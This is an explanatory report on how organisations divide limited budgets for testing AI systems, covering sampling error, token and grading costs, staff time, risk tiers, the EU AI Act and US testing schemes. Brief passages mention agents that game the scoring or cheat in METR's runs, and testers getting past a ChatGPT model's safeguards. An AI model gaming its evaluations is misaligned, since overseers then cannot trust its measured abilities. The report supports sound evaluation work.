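# Allocating a limited evaluation budget across many deployed AI systems

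## What is being allocated, and by whom

An evaluation of an AI system is a planned set of tests that informs a decision about whether to release, buy, restrict or switch off the system. Each evaluation uses computing time and the time of the people who write the tests and check the results. Organisations that build, buy or oversee AI now have more systems than they can test well, so they must choose which ones to test and how much computing and staff time to give each. The methods for choosing come largely from statistics and educational testing, a field with long experience of getting reliable results from a limited number of questions.

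The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides health care and benefits to former members of the armed forces, lists 367 uses of AI in its 2025 inventory. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, 138 are deployed, 21 are in pilot, 136 are in development or acquisition, and 72 are retired. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that 215 of the 367 are "high-impact", the federal label for uses in which AI is the principal basis for a consequential decision or action. These include a tool that summarises clinical data and a voice bot for call centres. Large companies have similar lists. The Singaporean bank DBS reports 430 AI use cases and more than 2,000 models.

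Suppose that Veterans Affairs had a fixed budget for one million test runs a year (an invented figure). In *Knowing When to Stop*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Pilditch (2026) calculates that testing a single model on a broad set of 200 tasks, with 1,000 questions per task and each question asked five times, takes one million calls. Testing one of the department's 159 systems in deployment or pilot this way would use the whole year's budget.

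### Five decisions, one inside another

A *model* is the trained network, and many products may share one. A *system* is what an organisation deploys: a model together with its instructions, tools, safeguards and users. The difference matters to anyone paying for tests. Government Executive counts 102 federal uses that run on some version of Microsoft's Copilot. Findings about the underlying model may carry over from one use to another, but the instructions, data and users differ, so the failures may differ too.

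A test set consists of *items*, each a single question or job. An item that requires an AI agent to act over many steps is usually called a *task*. A *run* is one attempt by a system at one item. Most models answer with some randomness, so a system can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next, and testers often run the same item several times for this reason. A *grader*, which may be a program, a person or another model, scores each run.

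With these terms, the holder of a budget has five things to settle:

1. which systems to test;
2. for which risks, such as wrong medical information, leaks of personal data or help with a cyberattack;
3. with how many items for each risk;
4. with how many runs of each item;
5. with how much compute for each run.

If every system gets the same evaluation, the total cost is systems × risks × items × runs per item × cost per run. Doubling any factor doubles the total, so under a fixed budget, increasing one factor leaves less for the others.

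METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents handle long tasks, provides an example of the lower levels. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process. Staff first connect the model to a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and adjust the setup on a small set of practice tasks. They then run every task in a larger set six times, about 1,000 runs in all, each with a time limit and a *token budget*, a limit on how much text the system may process. Afterwards they look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring, and check that the token budget was large enough. In theory the runs should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repair and several people review the suspicious runs.

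The check on the token budget guards against mistaking an exhausted budget for a lack of ability. An agent that runs out of tokens halfway through a task fails it, and the score may not show why. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute advised readers to interpret any estimate of a model's cyber risk alongside the compute used to produce it. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the institute added that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

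A *risk tier* is a group of systems that get the same level of testing because their possible harm is similar. An *allocation rule* is a formula or procedure that sets the number of runs for each system or item. The *value of information* is how much a test is expected to improve the outcomes of decisions. *Benchmark compression* estimates the result of a full benchmark (a standard test set) from part of it. *Adaptive testing* chooses the next item based on the results so far. *Sequential testing* checks results as they arrive and stops under a rule fixed in advance.

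### Who holds the budgets

Developers test models mainly to decide whether to release them. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. A release decision has a date, and results that arrive later can't change it. But a developer has few new models at any one time, so it can examine each in depth.

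Government institutes mostly provide early warning. The UK AI Security Institute has about 100 staff and £360 million in government funding, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. It has no regulatory power, so it uses its findings to persuade companies and inform security agencies. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security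 Testing*.

An institute of this kind makes some of its allocation decisions when it hires. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists separate teams for agent security, chemistry and biology, cyber, general assessment of frontier models, and systems in real-world use. Which risks get attention is therefore largely settled before any particular model arrives. The centre also cannot freely choose which systems to evaluate, because developers submit their unreleased models voluntarily.

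Outside evaluators such as METR publish figures that let readers compare models. Publishing these comparisons limits how evaluators can use their budgets, because they have to give every model comparable tests and often have to retest older models when the tests change. METR says that limited capacity leads it to skip some releases. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a figure. It prioritizes evaluations that bear on the risks of autonomous AI, but sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity.

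Organisations that deploy AI want to know whether a product works in their own setting, and many also have to satisfy a rule. US agencies, for example, must report on pre-deployment testing and monitoring for their high-impact uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lack some of the required information. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 445 high-impact uses in the government's own file, of which 45 have established pre-deployment testing and 82 have it in progress. Agencies left the field blank for the other 318, which does not prove that nobody tested them.

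Legal compliance favours spending on some evidence, however thin, for every system on the list. It also gives agencies a reason to dispute what belongs on the list, because a system that loses the high-impact label no longer has to meet the minimum standards. Agencies had until April 2026 to bring certain high-impact uses up to those standards or stop using them, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that several removed the label from some uses around that time. Some of those changes may have been sound corrections.

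Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* of 25 health-system executives found that 92% of organisations evaluate outside AI tools before deployment, but the depth of testing varies. Some run formal test cases with the vendor, while others run only a limited pilot.

### What the test has to find out

How a tester should divide the money between items, runs and compute depends on what they want to measure, which may be an average, a difference between systems, whether a dangerous ability is present, or how often a rare fault occurs. Knowing who is paying, and why, is not enough to decide this.

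The average is the simplest of these. A system passes some share *p* of *n* items, and the tester wants to know how far that share might lie from the one an endless supply of similar items would give. The usual measure is the standard error, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it for pass-or-fail scores as

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The true rate lies within about 1.96 standard errors of the measured one in 95% of such tests. For a system that passes half its items:

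| Items, one run each (n) | Calculation | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | √(0.25 / 100) | 5 points | ± 9.8 points |
| 400 | √(0.25 / 400) | 2.5 points | ± 4.9 points |
| 1,600 | √(0.25 / 1,600) | 1.25 points | ± 2.45 points |

The standard error of a measured pass rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. For a given number of items, the error is largest when the pass rate is 50%. At a pass rate of 90%, 400 items give a standard error of 1.5 points.

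The formula assumes that the *n* results are independent, and a budget can be misspent when they aren't. Repeating an item averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the luck of which items were chosen for the test. Miller considers a case in which the model's chance of answering an item correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1. On those assumptions, 1,600 runs on different items give a standard error of 1.25 points, while running 400 items four times each gives about 1.8. Related items also reduce precision. In MGSM, a mathematics test that puts the same questions in several languages, Miller found a standard error of 1.62 points after allowing for the overlap, against 0.86 from the simple formula. Someone who wants an average should therefore spend first on new, unrelated items, unless writing them costs much more than repeating the old ones.

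Comparing two systems is harder because both scores carry error. If each takes its own set of 1,600 items and passes about half, the standard error of the difference is √(1.25² + 1.25²), or 1.8 points, and the 95% margin is about 3.5 points either way. A two-point lead in such a test could easily be luck. *evalci* (2026), a paper that presents software for these calculations, makes the same point about benchmarks of a few thousand items. Miller recommends giving both systems the same items and analysing the difference item by item. Items that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other, so much of the error cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.25 points, which would otherwise take twice as many items.

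For a dangerous ability, the average success rate hardly matters. If an agent can break into a well-defended network even once in a hundred attempts, an attacker can let it try a hundred times. The standard error doesn't show when to stop testing, because it is the same for a pass rate of 1% as for one of 99%, and Pilditch argues that the system with the 1% rate calls for much more caution before testing stops. If a system succeeds at a task 1% of the time, ten runs have about a 10% chance of showing at least one success, and a hundred runs have a 63% chance. The money is best spent on repeated attempts at a few hard tasks, with large token budgets and skilled people trying to draw the ability out. The British institute's testers worked this way when, The Star reports, they spent about six hours getting past a ChatGPT model's safeguards.

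Rare faults need a different kind of test, because nobody knows in advance which inputs will trigger them. If a voice bot gives a caller dangerously wrong information once in 1,000 calls, a test of 1,600 varied calls would miss the fault about one time in five. The formula would then return a standard error of zero, which looks like certainty but only reflects the absence of failures in the test. Finding such a fault takes a great many varied runs, preferably cheap ones.

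The imaginary million runs at Veterans Affairs show how much the choice of allocation depends on the purpose. Spread evenly over all 159 systems and five risks, they allow about 1,250 runs for each combination. Concentrated on 20 systems, they allow 10,000. If the department wants averages, concentrating the runs cuts the worst-case standard error from 1.4 points to 0.5 but leaves 139 systems unmeasured. If a tested combination has a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs, the chance of missing it is 28% with the even spread and less than 1 in 20,000 with the concentrated budget.

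## Working out what one evaluation costs

Multiplying systems, risks, items, runs and cost per run gives the computing bill for a whole programme of tests. That product leaves out the people who build the tests and check the results, and it takes the cost of a run as known. For a single evaluation, a fuller formula is

cost = fixed cost + items × runs per item × (tokens × price per token + grading + machine time) + staff time for checking results

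The fixed cost covers designing the tasks, having people attempt them for comparison, building a secure environment for the agent and setting up access to the model. Models read and write in *tokens*, which are fragments of words, and providers charge by the token. Machine time is the cost of renting any other computers a run needs, such as the one where an agent executes its code.

### Tokens, models and scaffolds

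The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a comparison of AI agents based at Princeton University, provides one of the most detailed public records of these costs. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or $1.84 a run, to test nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. A *pass*, one run of every item in a benchmark, cost $13 on average for ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis, and more than $450 for Online Mind2Web, which tests the use of websites.

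Some reported costs are much higher. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts a single GAIA run at $2,829. GAIA is a set of questions that require web search, reasoning and tool use, and a run here is one full pass. A pass has 165 questions, according to the leaderboard page, *GAIA Benchmark*, so each attempt at a question cost about $17.

Even $17 is a lot for one question, and the scaffold accounts for most of it. The model was OpenAI's o3, and with a different scaffold it completed the same questions for $136 and got more of them right. *o3 Medium (April 2025)*, the leaderboard's page on that model, allows the same comparison on other benchmarks:

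| Benchmark | Scaffold chosen for the task | General-purpose scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | $136, 33% correct | $2,829, 28% correct |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repairs) | $483, 46% | $586, 0% |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | $15, 54% | $45, 20% |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | $120, 24% | $88, 22% |

The pattern for o3 doesn't hold for every model. On the last three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that the general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons, though usually less accurate. Hugging Face also describes a $22,000 study by Exgentic in which the most expensive agent configuration cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. A tester therefore can't determine the cost of an evaluation from the model's price list. A small trial with the exact model and scaffold is a safer basis for a budget.

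Agents are expensive because they work in steps. At each step the scaffold usually sends the model the whole history of the task so far, so the model reads the early material again and again. Many providers give a discount on such repeated ("cached") input. *TraceBench* (2026), a test of how well agents trace the causes of faults, lists prices per million tokens:

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
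|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $5 | $0.50 | $30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5 | $0.50 | $25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2 | $0.20 | $12 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | $0.30 | $0.059 | $1.20 |

The formula multiplies tokens by price, so using more tokens and charging more per token both raise the cost of evaluating a model. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, a 2025 article, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis paid $109 to run seven benchmarks on GPT-4o and $2,767 to run them on o1, which reasons at length before it answers. The o1 model produced 44 million tokens, eight times GPT-4o's 5.5 million. Its higher price per token accounts for the remaining factor of about three in the 25-fold cost difference.

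For ordinary computer tasks, figures from late 2026 are in the same range as HAL's average, but they are far higher for some other tasks. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of 300 web tasks, a pass cost from $166 for OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT 6.1 Sol to about $800 for a generic agent with Claude Opus 4.7. That is $0.55 to $2.67 per run, including retries but not the cost of hosting the websites. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts a pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software repairs that involve images, at more than $2,200 for the most expensive model it priced. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that *Embodied First Exam*, a test of AI in the physical world, costs $27.10 per attempt with GPT-6 Astra. The survey also warns that published budgets may omit abandoned runs and rejected attempts.

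Dollar figures also go out of date quickly. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of o3 fell by 80% after its release. A tester who records the token count as well as the amount paid can recalculate the cost when prices change.

### Grading and machine time

Grading is a minor expense in many evaluations. A model graded all 300 tasks in *WebArena-Pro* for less than $4. *PiSAs* (2026), which tests whether groups of agents serving several users share private information only where they should, called its graders over five times as often as the systems under test, but grading still did not make up most of the cost. The design of the system affected the cost more than grading did. A run cost $0.08 with a single agent, $0.23 with agents that talked to each other directly and $0.41 with a central coordinator.

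Grading becomes expensive when the work is long and has no simple right answer. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. They estimate that a 12-hour attempt at one paper with o1 costs $400, or $8,000 for all 20. The graders then have 8,316 separate criteria to check. A human expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt, so the researchers built an automated grader and compared its verdicts with those of people:

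| Model used as grader | Agreement with human graders (F1, maximum 1) | Grading cost per paper | Total for 20 papers, including attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 | $9,320 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 | $24,600 |

Grading an attempt with o1 would cost twice as much as producing it, with almost no gain in accuracy. The automated grader reads about 50 million tokens and writes 2 million for each paper. At the GPT-5.5 prices above, with no discount for cached input, that comes to $310 per paper.

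Machine time matters most when the agent has to train models of its own. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) consists of 75 data-science competitions from Kaggle. An agent has up to 24 hours for each, on a machine with one GPU (the type of chip that trains AI models), so one pass through all 75 can take 1,800 GPU-hours. At Hugging Face's price of $1.50 an hour, that is $2,700, and the tokens for OpenAI's o1-preview bring the total to about $5,500. The usual three runs of each competition would cost about $16,500. Some of that hardware may have been unnecessary. Chan and colleagues found that an agent based on GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of competitions with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, differences that are within the margin of error.

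The cost of evaluating a model design on The Well comes from GPU time rather than tokens. The Well contains 16 sets of physics simulations, which researchers use to train models to predict how a fluid, a star or a biological system will develop. Each new design has to be trained from scratch on every set. In *The Well*, Ohana, McCabe and colleagues (2024) limited each training run to 12 hours on one H100, a powerful GPU. Hugging Face counts five training settings for each set, so each design needs 80 runs, or 960 GPU-hours. At $2.50 an hour, that costs $2,400 per design, or $9,600 for the four designs in the original comparison.

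*Video2World* (2026) reports all three running costs for an evaluation in which nine agents each turned 222 videos into interactive simulations. The evaluation took about $9,700 in model fees, 1,044 hours of agent time and 286 GPU-hours of grading. At an assumed $1.50 per GPU-hour, grading added only about $430. Two of the nine agents cost about $14 a run and accounted for 63% of the model fees, while GPT-6 Astra achieved the second-highest score at about $6 a run. Leaving out an expensive model can therefore save more than trimming the test.

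### Building the test

There are few published figures for the cost of the work that comes before the first run. Starace and colleagues wrote the grading criteria for each PaperBench paper with one of its authors, and each set took several weeks from first reading to final approval. For a human comparison, they recruited eight people who held or were studying for doctorates in machine learning. Working part-time, they made three attempts between them at each of four papers. After a week, the researchers continued only the best attempt at each paper, for up to three more weeks, so they didn't have to pay for further work on the weaker ones.

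The human comparison in MLE-bench cost almost nothing, because Kaggle had already published the scores of everyone who entered the competitions. Chan and colleagues still had to screen 586 competitions by hand to find 75 suitable ones. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that connecting an existing benchmark to an agent takes up to a person-week without shared software, and hours with the software they built.

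These fixed costs affect the choice between new items and repeated runs. New items usually improve an average more than repeats do, as Miller's calculations showed, but the advantage can disappear when each item takes weeks to write. Another attempt at an existing PaperBench paper costs about $466 with grading, while adding a new paper requires the same spending plus weeks of expert time.

### Repeating runs and checking them

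Repeating an evaluation multiplies everything inside the brackets of the formula. Kapoor and colleagues ran most of their evaluations only once because repeating them was too expensive, so they could not measure how much the scores varied between runs. Hugging Face calculates that running everything eight times would raise their cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. By the time of *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), the HAL data had grown to 29,923 runs and 54 models, but only nine models had results on every benchmark. That paper attributes such gaps to the cost of running agents.

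Even a modest bill can lead researchers to skip repeat runs. *RestoreBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can fix failing simulations of power grids, cost $978 for 1,932 runs, about 51 cents each. It covered more models, networks and scenarios instead of repeating any of them. This is sensible for estimating averages, but it doesn't show whether an agent that fixed a fault once would do so again. With a small test and a cheap model, a tester can afford both broad coverage and repetition. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, runs each of its 47 tasks three times, at an estimated total of $202 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

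Some researchers avoid this expense by reusing published results. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) compared its machine-learning agent with published MLE-bench scores instead of running the rival agents, citing the cost of a complete run. That saves thousands of dollars per rival, but the comparison is weaker if the hardware or settings differ. Here the new agent had two GPUs, while the original setup had one.

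The cost of checking a result includes staff time as well as computing. At METR, staff prepare the model before running each task six times. For an unreleased model, they set up access controls and work around unfamiliar behaviour in the developer's interface. For a model with downloadable weights, they must find a hosting company that runs it correctly and stores none of the test data, since many of the tasks are private. After the runs, they use keyword searches and language models to help find those in which the agent cheated.

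At HAL's average of $1.84 per run, METR's roughly 1,000 runs would cost about $1,840, although METR's longer tasks probably cost more. The process takes at least one to two weeks, and one employee at an assumed $100 an hour costs $4,000 per 40-hour week.

Cutting this work can waste the money already spent on runs. After a costly set of runs, Kapoor and colleagues discovered that one scaffold for TAU-bench included test items among the examples it showed the model, and they had to discard the results. On three other benchmarks, about 40% of the failed tasks involved an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, so some of those failures may be due more to the test environment than to the agent.

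### Limits that money does not lift

A tester with enough money may still run out of time. Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) that some outside testers now get days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. A tester could not complete METR's procedure in three days on any budget, because more computers would shorten the runs but not the discussion of a suspicious result.

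Access can be just as limited. Axios reports that testers often share a single connection to the model, and the developer limits how many requests it will accept. Providers also restrict customers' use of public models. Kapoor and colleagues found that Anthropic's default limit at its highest spending tier was $5,000 a month, less than the estimated cost of one pass through PaperBench, and they needed special approval to spend more. Starace and colleagues wanted to include Claude 3.7 Sonnet in their comparison but could not finish the runs within Anthropic's rate limits. These limits can also distort a score. If the provider refuses a request and the scaffold does not retry, the run fails and the grader records a wrong answer even though the model never received the question.

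Some evaluations are expensive because they need scarce materials. Axios describes a request to EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said the company would have to buy information about these flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea. Twenty tasks would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million before the first run, and each would lose its purpose once someone published its flaw. One AI developer dismissed the problem, telling Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. That would be cheaper, but it would mean testing a hacking model on other people's systems.

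Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers get short deadlines and limited access because the tests are voluntary. Developers don't have to let anyone in, so testers "have to stay on their good side". Access has since begun to widen. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with such evaluators. Longer and better access would ease deadlines and rate limits but wouldn't lower the price of unpublished flaws.

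### One evaluation, fully priced

Suppose Veterans Affairs wants to test an agent that books appointments and answers questions about benefits. Its staff write 100 tasks and run the agent six times on each, as METR does, for a total of 600 runs. The token prices below are GPT-5.5's, and every other figure is an assumption, including a staff cost of $100 an hour.

In each run the model reads 100,000 new tokens ($0.50) and 300,000 cached ones ($0.15), and writes 15,000 ($0.45), so tokens cost $1.10 a run. Grading adds $0.05, and machine time adds another $0.05. The software flags one run in ten as suspicious, and two people review each flagged run.

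| Expense | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking 100 tasks | 400 hours × $100 | $40,000 |
| Human attempts at every task | 100 hours × $100 | $10,000 |
| Building the test environment | 40 hours × $100 | $4,000 |
| Setting up access and trying out the agent | 16 hours × $100 | $1,600 |
| Tokens | 600 runs × $1.10 | $660 |
| Grading and machine time | 600 runs × $0.10 | $60 |
| Reviewing 60 flagged runs | 60 × 2 people × ¼ hour × $100 | $3,000 |
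| **Total** | | **$59,320** |

Computing makes up little more than 1% of the total cost. Most published figures cover only computing, because the researchers either took their tasks from existing benchmarks or did not count their own time. Anyone who uses these figures to budget for a new test will set aside far too little money.

The first three expenses, $54,000 in all, don't recur if the department tests a second agent on the same tasks, so that evaluation would cost $5,320. Evaluating ten agents that do similar work would cost $107,200, or $10,720 each. Grouping similar systems before designing tests for them therefore saves money.

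Running each task 48 times instead of six would raise the computing bill for one agent from $720 to $5,760. If the software still flagged one run in ten, the cost of review would rise from $3,000 to $24,000. But with a model and tasks as expensive as GPT-6 Astra on *Embodied First Exam*, tokens for the original 600 runs would cost $16,260, and computing would become the largest expense in testing each additional agent.

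## Sorting systems into risk tiers

Testing the appointment agent costs $59,320. At that price, testing all 159 systems that Veterans Affairs has deployed or is piloting would cost $9.4 million, nearly the whole annual budget of the American government's testing centre. A department that can't spend that much needs a cheap way to choose which systems to evaluate fully. One way is to assign each system to a risk tier based on its description.

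### What puts a system in a tier

A tier is a rough estimate, made before full testing, of the harm a system could do. Severity comes first, because a clinical summary that leaves out an allergy could kill someone, while a wrong appointment time wastes a patient's morning. Ability matters because a model that can't find security flaws is of little use to a hacker. Autonomy and access to tools matter because they can let a system act on an error, for example by making a payment or deleting a record, instead of only displaying it. More users mean more harm from a common fault and a greater chance that someone encounters a rare one. It also matters how easily the harm can be undone, since staff can rebook a cancelled appointment but can't recall leaked medical records.

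Confidence in these estimates also matters. If two systems seem equally risky, but one has been monitored in use for a year and the other arrived last week, testing the new one is the better use of the budget because the result is more likely to change what the department believes about the system.

The assessor must then combine the judgements. With an average, several low scores can hide one very high one. Taking the highest score avoids this but moves most systems into higher tiers.

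*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), from the Responsible AI Institute, bases an agent's risk tier on its highest score. The framework is for agents that organisations build for their own use. An assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including supervision, authority to act, number of systems reached, reversibility, sensitivity of data and the number of people a failure would affect. The assessor also picks one of five levels of autonomy. A single 3, or the highest level of autonomy, puts the agent in the top tier. An agent whose highest score is 2 goes in the middle tier, and only an agent that scores 1 on every dimension can go in the lowest.

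The rules also put an agent in the middle tier if its average score is 1.5 or more. This condition makes no difference, because an average can't reach 1.5 unless at least one score is above 1.

Liu and colleagues applied the scheme to hypothetical examples of seven kinds of agent:

| Kind of agent | Average score | Highest score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 2.33 | 3 | High |
| Tool-using agent | 2.08 | 3 | High |
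| Physical agent, such as a vehicle | 1.92 | 3 | High |
| Decision support | 1.42 | 3 | High |
| Transactions and purchasing | 1.25 | 2 | Medium |
| Coding assistant (suggestions only) | 1.17 | 2 | Medium |
| Knowledge assistant | 1.17 | 2 | Medium |

None of them is in the lowest tier. Decision support is in the top tier only because some of these systems handle regulated data. At Veterans Affairs, the same rule would put every system that reads patient records in the top tier. The federal "high-impact" label already covers more than half of the department's uses, and a category that includes most uses is little help in deciding what to test first.

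The scores also depend on who assigns them. In the rubric, a 3 is for authority to execute full transactions, but the example agent for purchases and payments got a 1 for authority to act. A 3 would have moved it to the top tier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may interpret the rubric differently. None of the twelve dimensions measures the ability of the underlying model, so replacing a weak model with a strong one might not change any score.

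### Legal schemes

The European Union's AI Act sorts systems largely by what they are for. It bans some practices, imposes the most demanding duties on "high-risk" systems, requires disclosure for a third class and leaves the rest unregulated. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product or because it has a use the Act lists, such as recruitment.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet because a 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a summary updated in October 2026. One reason was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment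 mostly delayed the duties and left the Act's excessive demands in place. Companies can already work out which of their systems are high-risk, but they have few agreed standards for how thoroughly to test them.

The Act sorts general-purpose models by capability instead. Since August 2025, developers of the most advanced ones have had to evaluate them for systemic risks. A voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must bring out a model's abilities using methods that are at least state-of-the-art and that match the resources of people who might misuse it. They can, for instance, give the model more computing time, better tools or extra training.

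This makes each evaluation more expensive, but the Code also offers ways to save. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes a requirement for independent outside evaluation, with exemptions for developers who can't find a qualified evaluator and for models that are "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. Similarity depends partly on comparable benchmark results. The second exemption avoids paying twice for nearly the same evidence, but a benchmark that misses a new ability could make a more dangerous model look similarly safe.

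The American scheme has a single threshold. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing. A model with worrying knowledge of pathogens but ordinary hacking skills would fall outside this class. The testing centre's separate agreements with developers partly fill this gap because they also cover biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

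In practice, the government intervened before it had finished the framework. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a critical account from a Washington think tank, describes how the Commerce Department temporarily removed Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from public access by applying export controls to them on June 12. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still couldn't tell which models it covers.

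| Scheme | What it sorts | Main criterion | What the top class involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules for systems | Systems | Purpose | High-risk duties from December 2027 (some practices are banned outright) |
| AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Models | Capability | Evaluation for systemic risks |
| US executive order | Models | Cyber ability | Voluntary government access before release |
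| ARC | An organisation's own agents | Highest of twelve scores, or full autonomy | Outside validation and continuous monitoring |

METR chooses models case by case instead of sorting them into risk classes, and it gives priority to the risks of autonomous AI. All the models it added to its public list from December 2025 to May 2026 came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. METR warns readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models. It publishes a figure once the model is public and the estimate is solid, so a missing figure may only mean that METR hasn't tested the model or hasn't finished.

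### How much testing is proportionate

A high tier justifies spending more on evaluating a system, but it doesn't determine which tests to run. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) approach that choice through proportionality, a principle of EU law that limits what regulators may demand. Several of them work at the European Commission's AI Office but write in a personal capacity. They say an evaluation that a regulator requires must be suitable, necessary and balanced.

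A *suitable* evaluation provides at least a minimum of useful information about the risk. It should reflect real conditions, follow sound measurement practice and test abilities relevant to the harm. It should also be able to detect changes in performance, which a test that every model passes or every model fails can't do.

An evaluation is *necessary* if no other is at least as effective and less burdensome. The burden includes the cost of developing and running the evaluation and its intrusiveness, such as needing access to sensitive parts of the model. If two evaluations provide the same information and one costs half as much, the regulator may require only the cheaper one. Once the regulator discards every unnecessary evaluation, the more informative of any two that remain is always the more burdensome.

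The regulator then chooses from this set. The choice is *balanced* if the burden doesn't clearly outweigh the benefit, given the probability and severity of the harm, the confidence in those estimates and the developer's size. Mougan and colleagues also consider whether a developer's constraints are self-inflicted, so a release date that a company set for itself would presumably be a weak excuse for a short test.

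Because nobody knows the right level in advance, they suggest working upwards:

1. Start with cheap tests, such as simple prompts or multiple-choice questions. If the model clearly fails even simplified tasks, it is unlikely to succeed in the real world, and testing can stop.
2. If the results are inconclusive or worrying, or the model does so well that the test can't measure it, move to realistic tasks with longer runs and access to tools.
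3. Continue until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

Their example is an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of the three tests they consider, directs the model to specific pieces of code that contain planted flaws. A model that fails with so much help is probably not a threat, but success is weak evidence of what it could do alone. BountyBench is closer to the work of security experts and covers more stages of an attack, so it can show where a model gets stuck. It also takes more computing, and staff must set up several connected systems. CyberGym appears to be the most expensive, but its results are more precise because it has the largest and most varied collection of flaws.

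All three can be necessary in the legal sense, because each provides some level of information that the other two can't provide more cheaply. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval first and move to the others only if there are signs of higher risk. Mougan and colleagues give no prices or measures of effectiveness for the three and leave the final choice to judgement, so the case illustrates the reasoning but doesn't show how much money the procedure saves.

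Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the three stages cost $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 per model, and a tester has 50 models. If all 50 go through the first stage, 15 through the second and five through the third, the total is $700,000. Giving all 50 the most expensive test would cost $5 million.

About 80% of the saving comes from the 35 models that fail the first test. Compared with starting at the second stage, the first test pays for itself if

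cost of the first test < share of models it rules out × cost of the second test

At these prices, screening is worthwhile only if it rules out more than 10% of the models. It rules out 70% here, but that share will shrink as models improve, and testers of the most advanced models may do better to skip it. Even demanding tests can become too easy. METR measures how long a task, in human working time, an agent can complete with a 50% success rate. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

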